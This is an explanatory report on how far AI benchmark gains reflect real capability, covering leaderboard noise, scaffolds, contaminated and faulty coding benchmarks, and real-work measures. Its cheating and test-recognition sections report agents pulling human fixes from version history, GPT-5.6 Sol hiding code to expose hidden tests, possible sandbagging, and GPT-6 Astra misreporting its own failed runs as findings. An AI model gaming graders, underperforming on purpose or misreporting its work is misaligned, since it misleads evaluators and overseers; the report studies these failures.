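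LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the two scores agree within their margins of error. They do, but a company that picks the higher score still gains from the noise. LMArena has a stronger case against the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The paper puts the benefit at about 100 points for ten models in one place and about 50 for twenty in another, and LMArena points out that the size depends on a spread the researchers chose.

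LMArena's own estimate of the bias is about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. This implies a standard error of about 5 points, half that of the Cohere experiment, so the two estimates differ mainly because LMArena's uses more votes, which makes each score more precise. LMArena adds that the bias shrinks towards zero as new votes come in after release.

Some of the benefit from submitting several versions reflects differences in quality rather than noise. When the researchers submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059. A company that finds and releases a better version has made a real improvement, at least in what voters like. But this applies only if the company releases the version it tested. According to the operator's statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference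 without making that clear.

The operator, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a score from private testing is preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after release. A company that wants a score listed at an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will launch. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. Arena also publishes a list of retired models.

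Collecting fresh votes is the right way to correct lucky scores, because the luck doesn't carry over to a new sample. But companies can still test several versions privately and withhold the results, which Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to prohibit. So the public can't see how many versions a company tried before choosing one.

### When a test understates a new model

Poor elicitation causes the opposite error. Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview and a much larger model, Devstral-2, in two scaffolds. In R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE's developers had used to train it, the models scored 34.4% and 34.9%. In a minimal scaffold that neither was trained in, DeepSWE scored 31.4% and Devstral-2 scored 63.5%. Anyone who tested only in R2E-Gym would have missed that Devstral-2 could solve about twice as many tasks as DeepSWE.

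Output limits can also lower a model's score. In a test for version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes exceeded the maximum response length. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows longer responses, and they acknowledge that doing so might have helped.

Faulty tasks also make agents look less capable than they are. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the hidden test required agents to remove ".app" from a program's name, but the instructions omitted this requirement. No agent had passed the task. After Dan and colleagues added the requirement to the instructions, all five agents they tried passed.

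METR's tuning and budget checks guard against some of these errors. For open-weight models, METR must also find a hosting company whose version runs stably and correctly. This work takes time, and a new model is most likely to score too low in its first weeks, when testers are still learning how it behaves. If better scaffolds raise its score later, some progress will appear to have come after the release. When releases are closer together, testers have less time to correct a low score before the next model arrives.

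### What a fair comparison requires

The choice of scaffold depends on what the tester wants to measure. To measure how much the model itself improved, the tester should run the old and new models in the same scaffold, with the same tools, time and computing resources, and preferably repeat the comparison in a second scaffold in case the first suits one model better. To measure what users can now get done, the tester should give each model its best scaffold, as long as both scaffolds get equal effort and are tuned on tasks outside the test.

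Testers must also run both models on the same version of the test. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether old results remain usable. If the first number changes, testers must run every model again because the tasks or the agents' working conditions have changed. If the second changes, they need only regrade the old runs. If the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

The test also has to be large enough to detect the gain. An 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gain, at the usual 5% significance level, requires a standard error of about 1.1 points. The paired standard error is typically about 2 points on 500 tasks, so reaching 1.1 takes roughly 1,800 tasks with one run each. If nearly all the noise comes from variation between runs of the same task, running each of the original 500 tasks four times would be enough. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points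 unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

Outsiders can come close to these conditions by running the models themselves. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reran most of the benchmarks they compared, using fixed versions of closed models and the recommended sampling settings for open ones. Where they used other people's results, they matched the rules of those tests. Developers could make such checks much cheaper by publishing the result of every run on every task, along with its cost and settings. Anyone could then do the paired comparison, which is impossible with only the two percentages given in a launch post.

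## How much of a gain comes from training on the tests or from cheating?

A comparison between models can be unfair even when the scaffold, budget and tasks are the same, because one of the models may have seen the answers in training or found them during the run. Four mechanisms can change a score without a matching change in general ability.

| Mechanism | Effect on the score | How testers detect it |
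|---|---|---|
| Test solutions in the training data | Raises it on the leaked tasks | Ask the model to recite a solution, compare its answers with the published ones, or try new tasks of equal difficulty |
| Training on tasks that resemble the test | Raises it on that kind of task | Compare the gain with gains on unrelated tests |
| Faulty tasks or graders | Lowers it if correct work fails, raises it if wrong work passes | Have experts review the tasks and re-mark a sample of runs |
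| Reward hacking during the run | Raises it wherever there is a loophole | Read the transcripts, or close the loophole and run the test again |

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable to all four. Its problems and their human solutions, often with a release note about the fix, are public in repositories that many AI developers train on. It grades solutions with the projects' own tests, which programmers wrote to check one particular change, not to grade other people's solutions.

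Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly at first, then more slowly. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* tracks Anthropic's own results from 22.0% for Claude 3 Opus to 81.4% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The early increases were 9 to 16 points each, and the later ones were less than 4. The record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark.

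OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests required the solution to be written in one particular way. In a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function named get_annotation. That name isn't in the problem report, so a correct fix that calls the function something else fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the task description. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but the original programmer had fixed three at once, and the tests cover all three.

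These faults helped to expose the contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record score had risen in six months. Leaked knowledge could therefore account for a gain of that size, although GPT-5.2 may have inferred some of the missing requirements from the surrounding code.

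OpenAI also tested whether solutions had leaked into models' training data. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the solution and up to 15 turns to coax details out of three other models, while another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change and its comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix when given only the task's identification number. All three models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, had clearly been trained on some of the solutions. But OpenAI published only examples, not a count of affected tasks. Also, a model that can recite a fix on request doesn't necessarily use it when working on the problem.

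OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, saying that gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Scores kept rising. Tech Jacks Solutions, a minor site, lists a score of 95.0% for Fable 5 from the independent leaderboard vals.ai. If that run covered all 500 tasks in their original form, Fable 5 failed 25 and must have solved at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI had found faulty. Either it had memorized solutions, or it was good at guessing what the hidden tests required, or many of the tasks OpenAI called faulty were just difficult.

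Anthropic had already examined whether training on the tests explained the score of Claude Mythos Preview, which was 93.9% against 80.8% for Opus 4.6. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of part of the model's system card (the technical report published with a release), Claude compared each model-written patch with the human one and estimated the probability of memorisation. It counted copied comments as evidence, but not similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed the suspicious tasks from every model's score. At its main threshold, which removed 8 to 15% of the tasks, the 13-point lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

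Memorisation of this kind would explain at most about a quarter of the gain. The check would miss cases where a model remembered the idea behind a fix but wrote it differently. It is still the best available evidence that a contaminated benchmark can measure a large improvement.

### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in the same way, but withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that led to this. Automatic screening flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, confirmed 200 of them, and a separate group of engineers confirmed 249. The engineers found that some tests were too strict, and that in 9.4% of the benchmark the tests were so loose that incomplete fixes could pass.

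Datacurve, a startup with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, checked SWE-Bench Pro's grading. According to VentureBeat, it had ten model configurations attempt each of 30 random tasks three times, then used a language model to re-mark the results. SWE-Bench Pro's tests had accepted wrong solutions in 8.5% of cases and rejected correct ones in 24%. VentureBeat puts the total error rate at about a third, so both figures must be shares of all runs, and correct marking would have raised the average score by about 15 points. Datacurve has a commercial interest in the result, and its language model can make mistakes too, but OpenAI also found that many of the tests are too strict.

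Faulty tests can therefore understate how capable models are, and they can still exaggerate progress. A newer model that learns to guess the function names that such tests expect will gain points without writing better code. (Whether a project's maintainers would accept code that passes is a different matter.)

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose in eight months from 23.3%, GPT-5's result at the benchmark's launch, to 80.3%, the result Anthropic reported for Fable 5. The two models are 12.5 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For general ability alone to explain the rise, the benchmark's S-curve would need a slope of about 0.21, as steep as that of the ARC-AGI puzzles. With a slope of 0.1, Fable 5 should have scored only about 51%. Better scaffolds, training on similar tasks and copied answers could each explain some of the other 29 points.

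Dan and colleagues' repaired version fixed many of the faults, but strong models already solve nearly all of it.

### Why a lower score on new tasks proves little

At launch, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reported that most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best two scored only 23.3% and 23.1% on the new test. People often conclude from such a gap that the models had memorised the older public benchmark, and these results seemed to be a striking example.

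The new tasks were also much bigger. A solution in SWE-Bench Pro changes 107 lines across four files on average, compared with about 17 lines in a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks that METR (2026) examined. DeepSWE solutions add 668 lines on average, and the instructions are less than half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 39% on SWE-Bench Pro to zero on DeepSWE. Memorisation may have contributed to the drop, but a small model could easily fail every task of that size even if it had not memorised any SWE-Bench Pro solutions.

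Comparing two models helps to separate a new test's difficulty from memorisation of the public one. Suppose an old model scores 60% on a public test and 20% on a new one, and its successor scores 75% and 33%. The successor's odds of success are twice the old model's on both tests, rising from 1.5 to 3 on the public test and from 0.25 to 0.5 on the new one. If the S-curves relating ability to score have the same slope on both tests, the whole improvement carried over, and the successor scores 42 points lower on the new test simply because that test is harder. A successor that had only memorised more public solutions would still score 20% on the new test.

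Few comparisons exist between public tasks and fresh or private ones of similar difficulty, and the drops they show vary widely. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, lists Muse Spark 1.1 at 61.5% on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks and 51.5% on its private ones, both from Scale AI's standard leaderboards. The private tasks come from commercial code, which may be harder, so difficulty could explain the entire 10-point gap. When Anthropic altered questions from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, models did slightly better on the altered versions. Excluding METR's public tasks made little difference to most models' horizons, and the large drop for Opus 4.6 came mostly from four tasks.

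None of these comparisons suggests that frontier scores consist mostly of memorised answers, but they cover few models. Developers could test this far better by running each release on a private version of the test built to the same difficulty.

### How often do agents cheat?

A model with no memory of a solution may still find it on the test computer. SWE-Bench Pro's containers (the isolated systems in which agents work) included each project's full version history, which contained the human-written fix. Datacurve reported that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 retrieved the fix in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models retrieved the fix in about 1% of runs, and GPT models never did. Datacurve reviewed roughly 90 runs per model, so 12% is only about 11 runs. A conference talk summarised by AI Engineer also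 gives 25% and 18%, but as the rates at which the models tried to retrieve the fix, whether or not they succeeded.

If 18% of a model's passes are illegitimate, a score of 60% drops to 49% when testers count those runs as failures, and to 55% when they leave them out. The model might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut, so testers can only learn what it would score without cheating by closing the loophole and running the test again. To prevent such shortcuts, Epoch AI deletes the later version history from its SWE-bench Verified tasks and blocks network access. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro over copied solutions before OpenAI's retraction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

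METR sees the same problem on its own tasks and had published clear examples by June 2025. Its definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task forbids. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent "had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, says this happened in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks over eight hours in Time Horizon 1.1. The figure is a minimum because reviewers can count only the cheating they notice.

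If a model had the same success curve as Opus 4.6 and a time horizon of 12 hours, removing 16% of its successes on 12-hour tasks would lower its success rate there from 50% to 42%. If the curve kept its slope and shifted to match, the horizon would drop to about 7 hours, a loss of a little over three months of progress at the TH1.1 pace. Metavert concludes that reward hacking inflates the long end of METR's curves, but only undetected cheating inflates the published figures, because METR's standard method already counts detected cheating as failure.

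GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended more on the scoring rule than on the model's ability. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests' contents. In another, it extracted source code that stated the expected answer.

| Treatment of Sol's cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
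|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The top and bottom rows differ by about 4.6 doublings, or 20 months of progress at the TH1.1 pace. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, so it relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results from OpenAI, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

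METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can also change a model's cheating rate, so a higher rate may partly come from less explicit rules. METR closed some known loopholes in TH1.1, but a more capable model may find others that its predecessors missed.

### Models that recognise a test

GPT-5.2's reasoning on the Django task with the missing parameter included the words "hidden tests will check new behavior", although the problem report contained nothing about hidden tests. METR also observed what it called substantial situational awareness in Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment.

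A score can still be valid when a model recognises the test, because on a coding test, for example, the model still has to write code that works. But recognition gives the model a reason to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task, which would raise the score, or to underperform deliberately, which would lower it. METR raised the possibility of deliberate underperformance in its February progress report and has worked on monitors for both underperformance and cheating. The evidence of cheating is much stronger so far, so the larger known risk on capability tests is that scores are too high.

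Models' ability to recognise tests is a bigger problem when the test is of behaviour, because a model might follow the rules only when it suspects that someone is checking. It also makes the cheating figures harder to interpret. METR found Sol's misbehaviour fairly overt and took some comfort in that, since it suggests that worse tendencies would also show up. If later models appear to cheat much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection, so a fall in the detected rate would not be enough to show that scores had become more trustworthy.

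### When training for the test is real progress

Training on a kind of task can make a model genuinely better at it. Programmers improve by practising on programming problems, and reinforcement learning gives models a lot of this practice. If a developer trains its next model on thousands of realistic debugging tasks and that model fixes more bugs, customers who need bugs fixed get a better product, whatever the developer's reason for the training.

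A model can train on a test's public questions and still be scored fairly, as happened with the ARC-AGI puzzles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 at first stated that the model had trained only on the public training puzzles. Anthropic then corrected this, because the model had also trained on the public test puzzles, and replaced the published scores with results from a semi-private set on which the model had not trained. Its success on that set can't come from memorising the puzzles. The results are evidence of skill at this kind of puzzle, but much weaker evidence of other reasoning ability.

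*How to game the METR plot* proposed training models on cybersecurity contests, which made up much of METR's small set of tasks lasting a few hours. A model trained that way would get better at such contests, but its longer time horizon would not be evidence of equal progress in debugging or machine-learning research. Cloutier and colleagues note that developers can easily train for any public benchmark this way, by building training environments that closely imitate its tasks.

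What separates these cases is whether the gain carries over to tasks nobody trained for. Suppose an old model scores 60% on three tests of equal difficulty, and three possible successors all reach 75% on the public one:

| Test | Successor that memorised answers | Successor trained on similar tasks | Successor with more general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| New tasks of the same kind | 60% | 75% | 75% |
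| Other kinds of work | 60% | 60% | 75% |

Real models show a mixture of the patterns in the table. Claude Sonnet 4 looks most like the middle column, with a large gain at fixing code and almost none on Epoch's general index. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* put Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-Bench Pro, with a warning about possible memorisation, and a month or two ahead on average across many high-quality benchmarks. Roughly half of its lead on the coding test therefore carried over to the broader set. WeirdML's trend held steady while other measures accelerated, which also suggests that some recent gains are confined to the kinds of work that developers train for most.

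Outsiders rarely know what a developer trained on, so their best check is a test that didn't exist during training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch, their solutions were never submitted to the public projects, and its graders check what a program does instead of how its code is written. GPT-5.5 led the first results with 70%, 16 points ahead of Opus 4.7. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a September 2026 set of 34 much longer tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another language, with a budget of 20 hours each.

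Two tests that Epoch AI launched in mid-2026 gave very different results. In MirrorCode, which it developed with METR, agents rebuild existing programs, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, without access to the source code. The best model scored 56%, a strong result on work that can take a person weeks. But because the programs are real, their code may have been in the models' training data. In EBR-bench, models play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly to test whether they learn from their mistakes. As of July, Epoch had found little evidence that they did.

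## Do higher scores mean better performance in real work?

Even on a new test with clean tasks, a program usually decides whether the agent passed, whereas in most jobs a colleague or customer judges the work and may reject it for reasons that no test checks. Researchers have tried several ways to measure agents by that standard. Companies can study records of the work their staff hand to agents, experts can grade an agent's output as they would a colleague's, and a controlled trial can time people working with and without AI.

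A gap between benchmark scores and performance in real work at a given time does not show that performance in real work is improving more slowly. Real work can trail benchmarks by a constant delay while both improve at the same pace, as can happen with time horizons in different fields.

### Records of delegated work

OpenAI published detailed records of this kind in November 2026, covering tasks its researchers gave to coding agents. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

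Both the task lengths and the success rates are estimates. In an earlier analysis, published in September, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of past tasks and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could make the agents look better than they were. For example, if 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 47 failed and 13 were unclear, the reported success rate would be 46%, but the true rate would be 40% if all the unclear tasks had failed. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the rates in the two reports aren't directly comparable.

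The success rates for unaided work don't count successes in which a person stepped in, so they are lower than the share of tasks that ended with usable results. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Some of these interventions may have rescued a stuck agent, and others may only have added a request.

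Success also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve trained models. With rates this far apart, a change in what people delegate can look like a change in ability. If researchers at first delegated only the coding tasks, then switched to a mix of 39% monitoring and 61% coding, the average success rate would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The example is extreme, but OpenAI said monitoring was one of the uses that had grown notably since January.

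Changes in what researchers delegate could also make the trend understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI's researchers delegated more high-level and long tasks as the year went on. If the tasks within each length band also became harder, the agents improved by more than the records show. OpenAI warned that the figures do not isolate changes in capability. It could remove part of the bias by recalculating each month's average for a fixed mix of work, but this would not correct for tasks of the same type becoming harder.

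Researchers evidently find the agents useful despite the failures. The median researcher's daily use in October was worth $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Neither figure measures the quality of the work, and spending also rises when people switch to more expensive models. But in one internal support channel, researchers have been asking other teams for help less often, and one team has stopped holding its troubleshooting office hours.

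An agent that fails more than half the time can still save time if its results are quick to check. Suppose a task takes a person 3 hours, checking the agent's result takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. Delegating the task then saves an average of 0.19 hours at a 23% success rate and 0.88 hours at 46%, so doubling the success rate more than quadruples the time saved.

In interviews, OpenAI's researchers were less satisfied with the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about had come from people, but that Codex had helped generate key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra.

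The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings. The share can jump when models become good enough to lead one common type of task, so the increase is weak evidence of how fast Claude's ability grew.

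### What the records imply about time horizons

OpenAI's success rates can be roughly converted into time horizons with the curve that METR uses. The geometric middles of the two bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, which are one doubling apart, so the slope β is the difference between the log-odds of success in the two bands. For October,

β = ln(0.46/0.54) − ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.16 + 0.62 = 0.46

Solving the same curve for the task lengths with 50% and 80% success gives the horizons in the table.

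| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope β | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. This is similar to METR's fit for models since 2023, which has a doubling time of 4.3 months. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because the gains came disproportionately on longer tasks and the curve became flatter. As with Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, something other than length seems to cause many of the failures on short tasks.

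Two data points per month are too few for precise estimates. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 3 percentage points higher or lower, the 50% horizon would have doubled every three months or every eight. The same error in October would put that month's 80% horizon anywhere from 7 to 28 minutes. The October 50% horizon would vary less, from 2.0 to 2.4 hours, because it lies within the range of the data.

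### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such records contradict the most influential forecasts of AI progress. Naam compared estimated METR-style horizons at 80% success, converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with horizons based on internal data from OpenAI and Google. For matching models, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the whole frontier on 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

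Those ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes in the table, so Naam's reading of OpenAI's data looks sound. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have if it had followed the trend in METR's chart. Naam concludes that benchmarks, with their clear-cut tasks, exaggerate both what AI can do in messier work and how quickly it is improving.

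Google's figure comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is not significantly accelerating AI research and development end to end, and that people remain involved even though AI is taking over some components. This is consistent with a short horizon, but also with a much longer one if people still do the steps that slow down the rest.

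The first of Naam's three objections is that the Epoch index may not be the right measure. The 80% horizon of 26.7 hours does look too high. METR put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 70 minutes. Reaching 26.7 hours by 1 September would take 4.5 doublings in 208 days, or one every 46 days, more than twice as fast as METR's latest trend. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would have reached about 4.3 hours, roughly 20 times Naam's figure for OpenAI instead of 133 times. Barry's longer estimates of 80% horizons would make it about 40 times.

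Another objection is that Anthropic may be so far ahead that we can learn little about the frontier from its competitors' data. Public scores don't show a lead large enough to explain the gap, since GPT-6 Astra scored 2 points higher than Fable 5.1 on the index in September. Anthropic may have had a bigger lead with unreleased models. We can't tell from its published record of work led by Claude, because the share of work that a model leads can't be converted into a horizon. Naam criticises the company for publishing less than OpenAI.

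The objection about impossible tasks could matter most. Researchers may ask for things that no agent could do, such as tasks that depend on a system it cannot reach. If 15% of tasks were impossible and a model otherwise performed as Opus 4.6 does on METR's tasks, it would have to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would drop from 70 minutes to less than 7, while its 50% horizon would fall only from 12 hours to 6.6. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no model could succeed at more than 80% of them all.

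Failures on impossible tasks should count when deciding how much supervision an agent needs, because people at work do receive impossible requests, but not when measuring how long a task the agent can handle. METR repairs or removes broken tasks, which alone could produce a large gap between its 80% horizons and those from a study that counts such failures.

The two measures may also count human time differently. METR times people who are new to a task. When it tested this on its own code, contractors new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, 12 minutes for that researcher would correspond to 1 to 3.6 hours for one of METR's contractors. The upper end of that range is not far below the 4.3 hours that METR's trend suggests.

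Naam's ratios are therefore a poor measure of how much benchmarks exaggerate ability. The shortfall is real, though. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. Naam is also right that an agent able to do half of its two-hour tasks still needs close supervision. But the claim of much slower growth depends on the choice of an 80% success rate, where impossible tasks and small errors in the data have the most influence.

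### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Expert reviewers can check whether work that passes an automatic test is good enough to use. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written code changes for 95 tasks. The changes came from five models, ranging from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers judged each change as they would a real contribution, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

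The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68%. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a 34% approval rate would become 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

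Some of the rejected changes did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models. A benchmark that only runs tests would miss most of that difference.

The agents got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The study measured the quality of the agents' first drafts, which the benchmark score also appears to measure.

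METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that fails the tests. OpenAI's audit casts some doubt on this because it found serious faults in the descriptions or tests of at least 82 of the 500 tasks. In METR's check, the tests had wrongly rejected an acceptable change in one of 27 tasks, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as 19%. Correcting for the one in 27 hardly changed the results, but a much higher rate would narrow the gap between the tests' results and the maintainers' decisions.

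Approval rates also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the standard error of 5.5 points makes this weak evidence. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, one of the projects, approval rates rose faster than benchmark scores, though this could also be chance.

A slower rise in percentage points does not necessarily mean slower progress. Suppose a model's benchmark score rises from 30% to 66%, and its odds of passing review, a harder test, grow by the same factor as its odds of passing the benchmark. An approval rate of 15% would then rise to 44%, a gain of 29 points compared with 36 on the benchmark, for the same improvement in ability. Over the 15 months between the oldest and newest models in METR's study, this effect alone would make the approval rate rise by about 5 points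 a year less than the benchmark score.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested agents on the work its staff do, such as designing charts and planning research projects. For each task, employees listed what they would expect of a colleague's work, and a model's score is the percentage of those requirements it meets. In the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

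A score of 65% does not mean that an agent can do 65% of the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work behind those scores if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who relied on that report would have drawn a false conclusion, even if Astra had done the rest of the work well.

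A piece of work is usable only if it meets all its requirements. If a task has ten requirements and an agent has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. If the chance for each requirement rises to 82%, the agent meets all ten 14% of the time, and at 95% it meets them all 60% of the time. An agent whose ability grows steadily can therefore seem to make no progress towards acceptable work for a long time and then improve quickly.

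In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect a contractor to. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models are nearly tied at the top of Epoch's index.

The 17-point gap is a reason to be careful about choosing a model by its index score. The general index gives a lot of weight to maths and programming, while Epoch's tasks also include design and research planning. The October and November results are less useful for measuring progress. The best score rose from 65% to 82% in three weeks, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra had. Two rounds with few tasks are not enough to tell whether Anthropic's latest model improved unusually fast at this kind of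 work or simply suited these tasks.

Epoch's choice of tasks also hides some progress. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If researchers remove tasks once models master them, only tasks that models fail will remain. This is part of the reason no model passed any of the tasks in the study.

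### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also tested work that software can't easily score. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then graded. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The same account describes clear improvement. On the evaluation-design tasks, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". An evaluation can presumably clear that bar without being useful enough for METR's staff to adopt. The results suggest that performance is low but improving. However, two verbal ratings a year apart don't show how large the improvement was, so they can't be converted into doublings.

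Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Grading takes skilled people's time, which limits the number of tasks, and experts may disagree about what is good. Their standards can also rise as they see better AI work, which would hide some of the improvement. Having the same people grade old and new outputs together, without knowing which is which, would reduce this problem.

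AI researchers need good judgement because they have to choose what to work on before anyone can check whether the choice was right. Reinforcement learning is much harder to use when the reward depends on whether a research direction succeeds months later. Models may therefore keep improving faster at writing code for experiments than at deciding which experiments are worth running.

### Trials with and without AI

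Randomised trials are the most direct way to find out whether AI helps people finish their work sooner. METR ran one between February and June 2025, randomly deciding whether experienced open-source developers could use AI for each task on their own projects. METR (2026) restates the result as a 19% increase in task time with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At the time, the best models could solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

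The contrast surprised METR and many others, but the two results measure different things. A model that solves half of a set of well-defined problems can still slow down an expert who has to explain the task and correct the result. The maintainers' reviews suggest one reason, since about half of the changes that passed the tests would have needed more work. The trial tested tools that are now several generations old, so it doesn't measure the effect of current ones.

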